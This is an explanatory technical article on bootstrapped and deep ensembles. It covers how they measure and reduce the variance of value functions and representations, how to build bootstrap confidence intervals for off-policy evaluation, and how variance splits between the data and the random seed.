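# Bootstrapped ensembles: measuring and reducing the variance of learned value functions and representations

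## Value functions, representations and the statistical bootstrap

A bootstrapped ensemble is a group of models, usually neural networks, that learn the same task from slightly different versions of one data set. It combines the bootstrap, a statistical method for estimating how reliable an estimate is, with the machine-learning practice of training several models and averaging their outputs. Researchers build such ensembles because a network trained once gives a single number for each input, which doesn't show how much that number depends on the particular training data or the random numbers used in training.

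The number may be a forecast of the reward a game-playing agent will collect, a coordinate in the vector a network uses to encode an image, or the score a reward model (a network trained to imitate human ratings) gives a language model's answer. Reward forecasts are the easiest to start with because each is a single number with a definite right answer.

### Value functions and their targets

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from rewards instead of correct answers. At each step, it takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves network users on the ground and is running low on battery. Hovering over the crowd earns the most reward now, but flying off to recharge may earn more over the whole mission, because a drone with a dead battery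 earns nothing.

To weigh the two, the agent needs an estimate of all the reward still to come, and a value function supplies it. For an agent that follows a fixed rule of behaviour π, called its policy, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a state s as

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ], starting in s and following π.

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, E is the average over everything random, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum for one run is that run's return, so the value is the expected return. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. An agent with a good Q-function can act well by picking the action with the highest Q.

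One way to learn V(s) is to start from s many times and average the returns. Murphy points out that this estimate has very high variance, because every return adds up many random rewards, and that the agent has to wait for the end of a run before it learns anything. Temporal-difference (TD) learning removes the wait. After a single step from s to a new state s′ with reward r, it makes the update

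V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

The target r + γV(s′) is the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

Murphy's example is a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 for stepping out of the last cell into the goal. Every estimate starts at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The agent's first walk to the goal raises the last cell's estimate to 1. On the second walk, the middle cell's target is 0 + 0.9 × 1, so its estimate becomes 0.9, and on the third walk the first cell's estimate reaches 0.81. These values are correct, and they spread backwards one cell at a time because each earlier cell's estimate depends on the next cell's. Errors spread the same way, so if the last cell's estimate were wrongly 1.5, the middle cell's estimate would become 1.35.

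A table can hold the values of three cells, but a game with millions of possible screens needs a network. This creates a difficulty, since changing the weights to correct one state's value also shifts the values of others, including the s′ inside the target. The training then aims at a moving mark and can become unstable. The designers of the deep Q-network, or DQN, a 2015 system that learned Atari games from screen images, reduced the problem with a second, older copy of the network, the target network, which computes the targets:

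y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q_old(s′, a′).

DQN takes the maximum over next actions a′ because it learns the Q-function of the best policy, which would choose the best next action. It keeps the copy of the network frozen for a while, then replaces the copy's weights with the current ones. Another version updates the copy gradually, setting its new weights to about 99.9% of the old copy's weights plus 0.1% of the current network's.

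A network computes a series of internal vectors between its input and its output. These vectors, together with the directions or features that researchers read from them, are its representation of the input. Murphy mentions a 2010 system, older than DQN, in which the representation and the value function were trained separately. Its designers first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector from which it can rebuild the image. They then fitted a Q-function that computes Q-values from this vector, which is the representation. Both the representation and the Q-values change when the training changes, but only the Q-values of two networks can be compared by subtraction, because nothing in training forces the third coordinate of one network's vector to mean the same as the third coordinate of another's.

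### The bootstrap

Suppose an agent starts five times from the same state and collects returns of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9. Their mean, 5, is an estimate of the state's value. The direct way to find out how far off this estimate might be is to collect many more sets of five returns and see how much their means vary, but often the original five returns are all we have.

The bootstrap, which Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced, replaces the missing experiments with draws from the data in hand. It has three steps:

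1. Treat the n observations as if they were the whole population, each with probability 1/n.
2. Draw n observations from them with replacement, so that some turn up twice or more and others not at all. This is a resample. Compute the quantity of interest on it.
3. Repeat, and use the spread of the results as an estimate of how much the original quantity would vary from one real sample to another.

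One resample of the five returns might be 9, 4, 2, 9, 4, with a mean of 5.6. Another might be 2, 2, 4, 6, 4, with a mean of 3.6. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, few enough for a computer to run through them all, but for a mean there is no need. The deviations from 5 are −3, −1, −1, 1 and 4. Their squares add up to 28, so a single draw has variance 28/5 = 5.6. The mean of five independent draws has a fifth of that:

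bootstrap variance of the mean = 5.6/5 = 1.12.

The standard deviation is the square root, about 1.06. The estimated value is therefore 5, give or take roughly 1.

The bootstrap uses draws from five numbers to learn about the population they came from. Its justification is what Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls the plug-in principle, which is to substitute an estimate for something unknown. Statisticians do this whenever they use a sample's standard deviation in a formula in place of the population's. The bootstrap substitutes the sample's whole distribution for the population's. If the data resemble the population, the resamples will vary much as real samples would.

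With five observations the resemblance is rough. No resample can contain a return above 9, even if a sixth run might produce one. The bootstrap also underestimates the variance of the mean. The textbook formula divides the 28 by n − 1 instead of n and gives 7/5 = 1.4, so the bootstrap figure is (n − 1)/n times the textbook value, here 0.8. At a hundred observations the ratio is 0.99 and the difference hardly matters, but in very small groups it is large. Hesterberg recalls a British government survey with two people in each group, where the bootstrap variance would have been half the correct value. The calculation also assumes that the five returns are independent, which is reasonable for separate runs but wrong for successive steps within one run.

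For a mean, the formula makes the bootstrap unnecessary. The bootstrap is useful when there is no convenient formula, because step 2 works for anything a computer can calculate, including the output of a fitted model. Efron tested it on a simple classifier fitted to twenty points, ten from each of two groups. He used it to estimate how much the gap between the classifier's true error rate and its error rate on its own training data varied from sample to sample. The actual standard deviation of this gap was 0.143. The bootstrap estimates, each computed from a single sample, averaged 0.131 and were fairly steady across a hundred trials. Replacing the classifier with a neural network gives a bootstrapped ensemble.

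The obstacle is computation, since N resamples take about N times the computing of the original analysis, as Efron noted. Hesterberg recommends a thousand resamples for rough work and ten thousand for accuracy, which is trivial for a mean but impractical for most networks.

In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" usually means updating one estimate from another, as TD learning does with its target, rather than Efron's method of resampling data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, uses the word in the reinforcement learning sense, and so does Murphy. The two methods are unrelated, but a single algorithm can use both by training several Q-networks on resampled data while each of them learns from TD targets. It is safest to keep "bootstrap" for Efron's method and to call the other one TD learning.

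### Ensembles, bagging and deep ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks, called members, trained for the same task. The mean of the members' outputs on an input can serve as the ensemble's answer. The spread of those outputs, usually measured as a variance or standard deviation, is called disagreement.

Efron's bootstrap uses only the spread of the resampled estimates. Hesterberg stresses that resampling does not improve the estimate itself, since averaging the means of all 3,125 resamples gives 5 again. But resampling can improve models whose predictions change sharply when their data changes slightly. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, proposed training one model on each resample and averaging their predictions, or letting them vote when the output is a category. He called this bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating".

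The gain comes from an identity about squared errors. For a true answer y and any set of predictions,

average squared error of the predictions = squared error of their mean + variance of the predictions.

If the true value is 5 and two ensemble members predict 4 and 10, their squared errors are 1 and 25, which average 13. The mean prediction, 7, has a squared error of 4, and the difference of 9 is the variance of the two predictions. Averaging the predictions removes this variance but leaves the rest of the error, including any error the members share. The mean can also be less accurate than the best member. Here it is off by 2, while the better member is off by 1.

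Bagging therefore helps more when the members vary more. Breiman tested it on decision trees, which predict through a chain of yes-or-no splits and are unstable, meaning that their shape can change when a few data points change. Bagging cut the error rates of trees that predict categories by 6% to 77%, depending on the data set, and the squared errors of trees that predict numbers by 21% to 46%. He also counted neural networks as unstable. For stable methods, he found that bagging could make predictions slightly worse, because each member learns from a resample, which represents the population less well than the original data does.

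Resampling leaves each ensemble member with fewer distinct examples, which matters for large networks. A resample of N items contains on average only about 63% of the distinct items in the original, because a given item appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1 − 1/e as N grows. Networks tend to improve with more data, and their random starting weights and the random order of training examples already make them differ from one another. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, therefore trained every member on all the data and varied only the starting weights and the order of examples. They recommended five members by default, and in their experiments bagging made the results worse.

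An ensemble of this kind is called a deep ensemble. It takes less computation than a bootstrapped ensemble and is often more accurate. Disagreement among its members shows how much the output depends on the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. It doesn't show how much the output would change with a fresh sample of data, which Efron's bootstrap estimates.

### What disagreement can be used for

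Uncertainty about an outcome can have two sources. Before a bent coin has been tossed, nobody knows how often it will land heads. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with evidence. Ten thousand tosses might show that the rate is close to 70%, but the result of the next toss is still uncertain. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the outcome itself, and more tosses won't reduce it.

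The five returns reflect both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their variance, 5.6, estimates how much one run differs from another, which is aleatoric as long as the policy and the environment stay the same. The variance of their mean, 1.12, estimates the epistemic uncertainty, which is what is still unknown about the state's value. With five hundred returns of the same spread, the variance of the returns would still be 5.6, but the variance of their mean would fall to about 0.01.

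An ordinary Q-network outputs only an expected return, not the scatter around it, so disagreement among Q-networks reflects only epistemic uncertainty. To include the noise as well, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each ensemble member predict a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble's total variance is then the average of the predicted noise variances plus the variance of the predicted means. If three members predict means of 4, 5 and 6, each with a noise variance of 5.6, the total is 5.6 + 0.67, or about 6.3. On a toy problem with twenty data points, they found that this worked better than the common shortcut of treating the spread of the means as the total uncertainty.

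Ensembles have three main uses, and each requires something different of the members. One is to measure variance, meaning how much a learned quantity would change if someone repeated the training. Murphy warns that reinforcement learning results can vary so much between runs that it is hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment, and suggests the bootstrap as one way to compute error bars. To measure variance, the members have to differ in the source of variation being studied, whether that is the data, the seed or both. With only five members, the estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by about a third if the outputs are roughly normally distributed.

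Ensembles can also reduce variance by averaging, which requires only that the members' errors are not all the same. TD learning can use an ensemble to compute its targets as well. Murphy describes REDQ, which trains more than two Q-networks and builds each target from the lowest estimate in a random subset of them. The ensemble lowers the targets' variance, and taking the minimum counters Q-learning's tendency to overestimate.

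The last use, flagging doubtful outputs, is the most ambitious because it treats disagreement on a particular input as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Encouragingly, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that their ensembles gave higher uncertainty on inputs unlike anything in the training data. But the identity behind bagging shows that disagreement measures only the variance term, not the error of the mean, so an ensemble can be wrong without giving any warning. For example, five networks trained on the same faulty reward records may agree almost perfectly on a value that is far from the truth.

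## How the data are resampled, and when bootstrap intervals on a policy's value are valid

Efron's bootstrap draws n items with replacement from a data set of n. When the items are training examples, this weights each example's loss by the number of times it was drawn, which may be zero. Other resampling schemes produce the weights differently, and some suit neural networks or growing data sets better.

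### Four kinds of weights

A large resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, so the other 37% get a weight of 0. Another 37% or so appear exactly once, 18% twice, and 8% three times or more. Statisticians call these counts multinomial weights.

Multinomial weights need a fixed n, which an agent that is still collecting data doesn't have. Vuong and Tran (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization*, avoid this problem by using a standard result: for large n, the count for each example approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which doesn't depend on n. Their agent trains an ensemble of networks to predict its environment's response. For each transition it records (a state, an action, the reward and the next state), it draws a separate Poisson number for each member and adds that many copies to the member's own data set. A member that draws 0 never trains on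 that transition. Vuong and Tran point out that many earlier systems drew new resamples at every training iteration. Every member therefore eventually trained on all the data, which removed much of the benefit of resampling.

Leaving out a third of the data can do harm when it removes the only example of its kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, describe the Bayesian bootstrap, which keeps every example and gives each a random weight. For each example they draw a number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then divide it by the average of the draws. The results are called Dirichlet weights. For the returns 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9, the draws might be 0.4, 1.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6. These average 1, so dividing leaves them unchanged, and the weighted mean is 5.8.

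The simplest scheme is to flip a biased coin for each example and each member to determine whether that member trains on that example. The results form a mask. Masks take little memory, and Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble of Q-networks, uses them. *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) describes a version for TD learning with a fair coin, in which each copy of the learner either skips an update or doubles it.

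The coin's bias matters if the spread is to mean anything. Zhang and colleagues prove, under conditions discussed below, that for large data sets the variance of the resampled estimates is k₀ times the variance it is meant to estimate, where

k₀ = variance of the weights / (mean of the weights)².

For multinomial, Poisson and Dirichlet weights, k₀ is 1. For a mask that keeps each example with probability p, k₀ is (1 − p)/p. This is also 1 when p is 0.5, but it falls to 0.25 when p is 0.8, which makes the members' standard deviation half what it should be. Dividing each deviation by √k₀ corrects this. Zhang and colleagues include the correction in their formula for a confidence interval but omit it from their step-by-step algorithm, so anyone who follows the algorithm with a mask that keeps more than half the examples will get intervals that are too narrow.

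### Single steps or whole episodes

Reinforcement learning data usually come as episodes, which are runs from a starting state to an end. Separate episodes can be independent, as the bootstrap requires, but the steps within one episode are not.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a log holds ten episodes of ten steps each, and in every episode the rewards are either all 1 or all 0, with equal probability. The log contains only ten independent samples, so the variance of the average reward per step is 0.25/10 = 0.025. Resampling single steps treats all hundred rewards as independent and gives a variance of about 0.0025, which makes the estimated standard deviation less than a third of the true one.

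Resampling single transitions can also overestimate the variance of a value estimate. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of resampling on Taxi, a small simulated driving task, with enough episodes to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. The true variance of the estimation error was 0.16. Resampling whole episodes also gave 0.16, but resampling single transitions gave 0.39.

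More recent results make the difference look smaller. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared resampling single transitions with resampling whole episodes on two small problems, and found nearly identical intervals once there were 500 episodes. With ten episodes of Cliff Walking, a grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, the 95% intervals were on average 117 points wide for single transitions and 20 for whole episodes. The methods may agree on large data sets because value estimation depends on the gap between each step's target and its expected value. If the value function is right, this gap averages zero whatever happened before it, so the gaps within an episode are uncorrelated even though the states are correlated. That doesn't explain the Taxi result, however.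 Resampling whole episodes worked in both studies and is the safer choice.

Sometimes a log has no independent episodes to resample, either because it is one long run or because the policy that collected it changed in response to earlier episodes. *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (2026) covers the single long run. It estimates the environment's transition probabilities, simulates new data from them and proves that this reproduces the distribution of the estimation error as the run gets longer. It extends the result to episodes by linking them into one chain with a fictitious "reset" action.

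### Fitted Q-evaluation

The bootstrap can give a valid confidence interval on a policy's value in one setting, off-policy evaluation. This means estimating the value of one policy (the target policy) from data collected under another (the behaviour policy). For example, a hospital might use records of past treatment to estimate how well a new treatment rule would do before trying it on patients.

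Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, does this with a series of ordinary regressions. For episodes of at most H steps, it starts from the end, where no reward remains and the Q-function is zero. It then works backwards. At each stage h it fits a Q-function to the targets

y = r + average of Q_{h+1}(s′, a′) over the actions a′ the target policy might take in s′.

After H regressions, the average of Q₁ over the starting states and the target policy's first actions is the estimated value.

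Suppose an agent starts in a hallway, and walking ahead takes it to room X or room Y at random. In either room it can open a box or leave. The target policy always walks ahead and opens the box, and the log holds three episodes:

1. The agent reached X, opened the box and received 6.
2. The agent reached Y, opened the box and received 2.
3. The agent reached X, left and received nothing.

The first regression gives opening the box a value of 6 in X and 2 in Y. The second regression fits the value of walking ahead to the targets 6, 2 and 6, which average 4.67. Episode 3 contributes even though the agent left the box alone, because it adds to the evidence on how often X comes up, which was two times out of three. Averaging only the two episodes that followed the target policy throughout would give 4.

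The bootstrap repeats the whole procedure on resampled episodes. With K episodes in the log, Hao and colleagues construct a 90% interval as follows:

1. Run FQE on the full log to get the estimate v̂.
2. Draw K episodes with replacement.
3. Run all H regressions again on this resample to get a new estimate v*, and record the error v* − v̂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Find the 5% and 95% quantiles of the errors, q₅ and q₉₅. The interval runs from v̂ − q₉₅ to v̂ − q₅.

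The quantiles swap places because resampling from the log imitates how the log was sampled from the world. If v̂ is 10 and the quantiles are −1 and 3, then estimates from resamples can easily be 3 too high. The original estimate might also be 3 too high, so the interval has to extend down to 7. It might instead be 1 too low, so the interval extends up to 11. A simpler method uses the quantiles of the resampled estimates themselves as endpoints, which would give 9 to 13. The two methods agree only when the errors are symmetric around zero.

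The variance of these bootstrap errors also estimates the variance of v̂. If two policies are evaluated on each resample, the correlation between their errors helps in comparing the policies, for example when doctors are choosing between two treatments.

Every resample needs H new regressions. To reduce this computation, Hao and colleagues first pick a random subset of the episodes, as few as √K, and then draw K episodes with replacement from that subset. The regressions run faster because they involve few distinct episodes. The error is then the difference between the resample's estimate and the subset's estimate.

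### What the theory guarantees

Hao and colleagues prove that this bootstrap is consistent. As the number of episodes grows, the distribution of v* − v̂ for a given log and the distribution of v̂ − v, where v is the true value, approach the same normal distribution after scaling by the square root of the sample size. The proportion of repeated experiments in which a 90% interval contains the true value, called the interval's coverage, therefore approaches 90%.

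The proof requires independent episodes and a Q-function that is a weighted sum of fixed features, with data varied enough to determine every weight. It also requires policy completeness, which means the regression can represent the expected targets computed from any function it can represent. Without this, a backward step can introduce an error that no amount of data removes. Every resample repeats the error, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

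Zhang and colleagues extend the result from weighted sums to smooth functions in general and present it as applicable to neural networks. But their theorem assumes that only one setting of the parameters solves the regression equations. An ordinary network breaks this assumption, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function. The theorem is therefore encouraging for networks but doesn't prove that the result holds for them.

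Hao and colleagues recommend having more than 50 episodes for bootstrap intervals. They tested 90% intervals on a version of Cliff Walking with random slips. With only ten episodes, the intervals contained the policy's true value too rarely. Coverage approached 90% with more episodes, and the intervals were far narrower than those of an older method with guaranteed coverage. The tests used 100 resamples, a tenth of what Hesterberg suggests for rough work, so the bootstrap quantiles were somewhat noisy.

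They also applied the method to a simulator of sepsis treatment, with a three-layer network as the Q-function. They plotted joint confidence regions for the values of two policies, using 100, 300 and 500 episodes. The regions looked reasonable, but a few plots are much weaker evidence than a count of how often the intervals contain the true value over hundreds of data sets.

### Too little data, or the wrong data

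Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) proved in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that bootstrap intervals become correct as the data grow if transitions are sampled independently and rewards are bounded. The proof also assumes that every state and action the target policy might visit has at least some fixed minimum probability of appearing in the log.

The hallway example shows why. Only episode 1 records what happens when the agent opens the box in X. Of the 27 possible resamples, 7 include episode 3 but not episode 1, so in these the agent reaches X but there is no record of what opening the box does. FQE must then use a default value, perhaps zero, and the estimate jumps. The mathematics behind the bootstrap requires the estimate to change smoothly when the data change slightly, and this jump violates that requirement. Kostrikov and Nachum acknowledge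 that their coverage condition almost never holds with continuous states or actions.

Their first remedy is to smooth out the jump. For an action that makes up a share d of the data, they replace the observed average reward with

(d × observed average + κ × default) / (d + κ),

and treat the transition probabilities the same way. Suppose the observed average is 6, the default is 0 and κ is 0.1. The estimate is 4 when d is 0.2, about 0.5 when d is 0.01, and 0 when the action is missing. The bootstrap is now valid whatever the data cover, but what it gives is an interval for the smoothed value, which may be far from the true one. For networks, Kostrikov and Nachum use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to similar effect.

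A separate problem is that the bootstrap tends to understate the variance when samples are small, as it did for the five returns. With a single transition, every resample is identical and the interval shrinks to a point. The second remedy is to add two copies of every transition to the data, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower one. An action that appears only once in the log can then have different rewards in different resamples.

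On Frozen Lake, another small grid game, Kostrikov and Nachum measured coverage over 200 random data sets. Plain bootstrap intervals from fewer than 50 episodes contained the true value much too rarely. Raising and lowering the rewards by a quarter of their standard deviation brought coverage close to the intended level, usually a little above it.

Their tests on three simulated robots were harder. Without weight decay, some FQE intervals were so far off that they fell outside the plotted range. Weight decay made the intervals much more stable, though some on HalfCheetah, a running robot, missed the true value because regularization biased the estimates. In early experiments, an ensemble trained without resampling gave poor intervals.

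### Bootstrapping with a learned model

Another way to evaluate a policy is to simulate it in a learned model of the environment. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) resampled whole episodes, fitted a model to each resample and computed the target policy's value in each model. They wanted a lower bound that would exceed the true value at most 5% of the time, so they took the 5% quantile of 2,000 such estimates.

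The main alternative was importance sampling, which weights each logged return by how much more likely its actions are under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. The weight is the product of the probability ratios for each action, so if the target policy is 1.8 times as likely to take each of twenty actions, the weight is about 127,000, and that one episode can dominate the estimate. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, and on a navigation task with cliffs, the models gave tighter bounds than importance sampling from less data. Error rates were mostly within the permitted 5%, except when there were only two episodes.

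Hanna and colleagues also tested a model of the wrong kind. The motion in their navigation task was linear, but they fitted a model with squares and cubes of the state and no linear terms. Its lower bound quickly settled well below the policy's true value, and more data didn't help. A model that overestimated the policy's value would have been more dangerous, since the bound could then have settled above the true value. When the model's quality is in doubt, they recommend an estimator that uses the model only to reduce the variance of importance sampling. That estimator can't be used when nobody knows how the behaviour policy chose its actions, as with many medical records, and a model may then be the only option.

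Wang and colleagues instead fit one model to the whole log, simulate many new logs from it under the behaviour policy, and evaluate the target policy on each. The model can combine steps from different episodes, so the method also works with fragments of episodes. They prove that the method is consistent for problems with finitely many states and actions, again provided that the data cover everything the target policy does.

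On a simple two-state problem with 100 episodes, their 95% intervals averaged 1.36 in width, compared with 1.53 for resampled episodes, and coverage was about the same. Cliff Walking was harder because the near-optimal target policy differed from the one that collected the data. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals on Cliff Walking, followed by their average width.

| Episodes in the log | Resampled episodes | Resampled transitions | Simulated from a model |
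|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 | 72%, 687 |
| 100 | 99%, 67 | 100%, 264 | 86%, 96 |
| 200 | 94%, 5.6 | 90%, 5.5 | 88%, 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 |

Each coverage figure comes from 100 data sets, so differences of two or three points mean little. The intervals in the row with 72% coverage are narrower, but they miss the true value more than a quarter of the time, which is clearly too often. The other two methods have better coverage with 50 episodes, but an interval 944 points wide is useless in a game where the penalty for falling off the cliff is 50. With 500 episodes, the choice of method makes little difference.

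All these intervals assume that the policy was chosen without looking at the log. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that nearly all work on off-policy intervals makes this assumption, and that intervals become especially difficult when the policy is an estimate of the best one and several policies tie for best. A simpler problem arises when an engineer trains twenty policies on a log and keeps the one with the highest estimate on the same log. That estimate is probably too high, and an ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't allow for the selection. Evaluating the chosen policy on held-out episodes avoids this. Q-learning has a similar problem at every update, because the maximum in its target uses the same estimates to select the next action and to value it.

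## How much variation comes from the data and how much from the random seed

When twenty networks trained on different resamples give different values for the same state, resampling explains only part of the spread. Each network also starts from its own random weights, so the estimates would differ somewhat even if all twenty were trained on the same data. The bootstrap theory for off-policy evaluation does not account for this variation, because it covers regressions in which the data alone determine the estimate.

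### Splitting the variance

Let f(D, s) be the output, on one fixed input, of a network trained on data D with random seed s. The law of total variance splits the variance of this output into two parts:

Var[ f(D, s) ] = E_D[ Var_s( f | D ) ] + Var_D( E_s[ f | D ] ).

The first part, the seed variance, is the variance between seeds when the data stay the same, averaged over possible data sets. The second part, the data variance, is the variance across data sets of the average over all seeds.

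The members of a deep ensemble share their data, so their spread estimates only the seed variance. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member usually has its own resample and its own seed, and the spread estimates the sum of the two parts. Separating them takes a grid, with several seeds trained on each of several resamples. Here is a small one:

| Resample | First seed | Second seed | Mean | Variance |
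|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 11 | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 11 | 10 | 2 |

The variances within the resamples average 6, which estimates the seed variance. The three means, 10, 13 and 10, have a variance of 3, and it is tempting to call this the data variance. But each mean averages only two seeds, so seed noise alone would give the means a variance of 6/2 = 3. Subtracting it leaves

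estimated data variance = 3 − 6/2 = 0.

A variance computed from three means has a standard error about as large as the variance itself, so this result doesn't prove that the data are unimportant. In another grid, the subtraction could give a negative number. More seeds per resample make the correction smaller, and more resamples make the estimate more precise.

The split also shows what averaging can achieve. As Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, point out, the mean of m networks trained on the same data has variance

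data variance + (seed variance)/m.

If the data variance is 3 and the seed variance is 6, a single network has a variance of 9, and the mean of five networks trained on the same data with different seeds has a variance of 4.2. Adding more seeds cannot bring the variance of the mean below 3.

### Image and text classifiers

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained such grids for classifiers, which output a probability for each class. They split entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a prediction is H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 bits when the network is certain and 1 bit when it gives two classes even odds. They measure an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty by its mutual information:

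entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

This is zero when all the members give the same probabilities, even if those are 50–50, and it grows as the members disagree. In a grid, it splits into two parts:

resampling part = H(average of all networks) − average over resamples of H(average over seeds)

seed part = average over resamples of H(average over seeds) − average H of the single networks.

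Suppose two networks trained on one resample with different seeds give a skin lesion a 0.9 and a 0.5 chance of being malignant, and two trained on another resample give it 0.5 and 0.1. The average of all four predictions is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The averages for the two resamples, 0.7 and 0.3, each have an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the mean entropy of the four individual predictions is 0.73 bits. Resampling therefore accounts for 0.12 bits (1 − 0.88) and the seed for 0.15 bits (0.88 − 0.73).

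Jain and Bates used four data sets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has 1.28 million in a thousand classes, and they shrank these images to the size of CIFAR-10's. For both, they trained a ResNet-18 image network from scratch. The ISIC set has only 900 training images of skin lesions, so they trained a small network on features from an existing image network. For AG News, which has 120,000 news articles on four topics, they fine-tuned a small language model, TinyBERT.

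For three of the data sets, they drew ten sets of Dirichlet weights, trained ten models with different random seeds on each set, and trained a deep ensemble of ten models on the unweighted data. ImageNet would have taken too much compute at that scale, so they used four sets of weights, four seeds per set, and a deep ensemble of four. The first two columns of figures below are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs. The last column is the rank correlation between the deep ensemble's uncertainty and the part of the variation that comes from the seed, which would be 1 if both ranked the inputs in the same order.

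| Data set | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On every data set, the random seed contributed more variation than the data did, and the deep ensembles closely tracked the seed's contribution. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

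The small ensembles probably make the resampling part look too large, because Jain and Bates computed it from plain averages, without the seed-noise subtraction used in the example above. For a grid of k resamples and k seeds, this adds roughly 1/k to the first ratio when the spread is small and the seeds are independent. The added amount is about 0.1 for a ten-by-ten grid but 0.25 for ImageNet, where the true ratio may be nearer a quarter than a half. Correcting for it strengthens their conclusion on this point.

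Jain and Bates prove that for large data sets the bootstrap estimate of mutual information approaches the Bayesian value. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities and that only one does. They admit that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Under these assumptions the seed also has no effect, since a model with a single best fit reaches it from any start. The theorem therefore justifies resampling the data, but most of the uncertainty in the experiments came from the seed.

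The ISIC and AG News figures also don't measure how much the results would change if the pretraining were repeated, because all the networks for each task were built on the same pretrained model.

Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. This is reasonable when much of the variance comes from the seed, but more data can reduce both the seed variance and the data variance. In a simulation in *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) found that seed variance also fell as the training set grew.

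### Why different seeds give different functions

An ordinary linear regression with enough data has one best set of weights, and every training run reaches it regardless of the seed. But a neural network's training loss has many separate minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The networks' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, but different weights can give the same function, so they also compared the predicted labels. Checkpoints from a single run mostly gave the same labels. When the networks came from different starts, their labels differed on many more images.

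They then made variants of a single trained network, for example by randomly switching off some of its units or adding noise to its weights. These variants had a worse combination of accuracy and variety than networks trained from new starts. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

Seed variance can be large even when data are plentiful, because many different functions fit the training data about equally well. It also depends on the learning method. For example, fitting a line to five noisy points by least squares gives the same line for every seed, even if that line is unreliable.

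### Regression with noisy targets

In an experiment from *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) found that data variance was larger than seed variance. They fitted a random forest to a real data set on protein structure and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could repeatedly generate new noisy targets for the same inputs. They trained 50 networks on the same set of targets and another 50 each on its own set. The variance of the first group estimates the seed variance, and the extra variance of the second group estimates the data variance.

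With fewer than about 5,000 training points, the data contributed more variance than the random seed. As the number of training points N grew, the data variance fell at a rate closer to 1/√N than to the faster 1/N of classical models. The experiment may understate the data variance, because a fresh sample would contain new inputs as well as new targets.

Noise in the targets may explain much of the difference from Jain and Bates. Relabelling photographs of cats would change few labels, but a fresh set of noisy measurements can change a fitted curve substantially. The protein networks were also tiny, with hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units.

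Data variance doesn't always dominate when targets are noisy and data are scarce, though. On four other simulated data sets, Sluijterman and colleagues estimated that the seed variance was larger than the data variance. For example, the seed variance was 1.52 and the data variance 0.91 on Boston Housing, and they were 6.45 and 6.02 on a data set about concrete strength.

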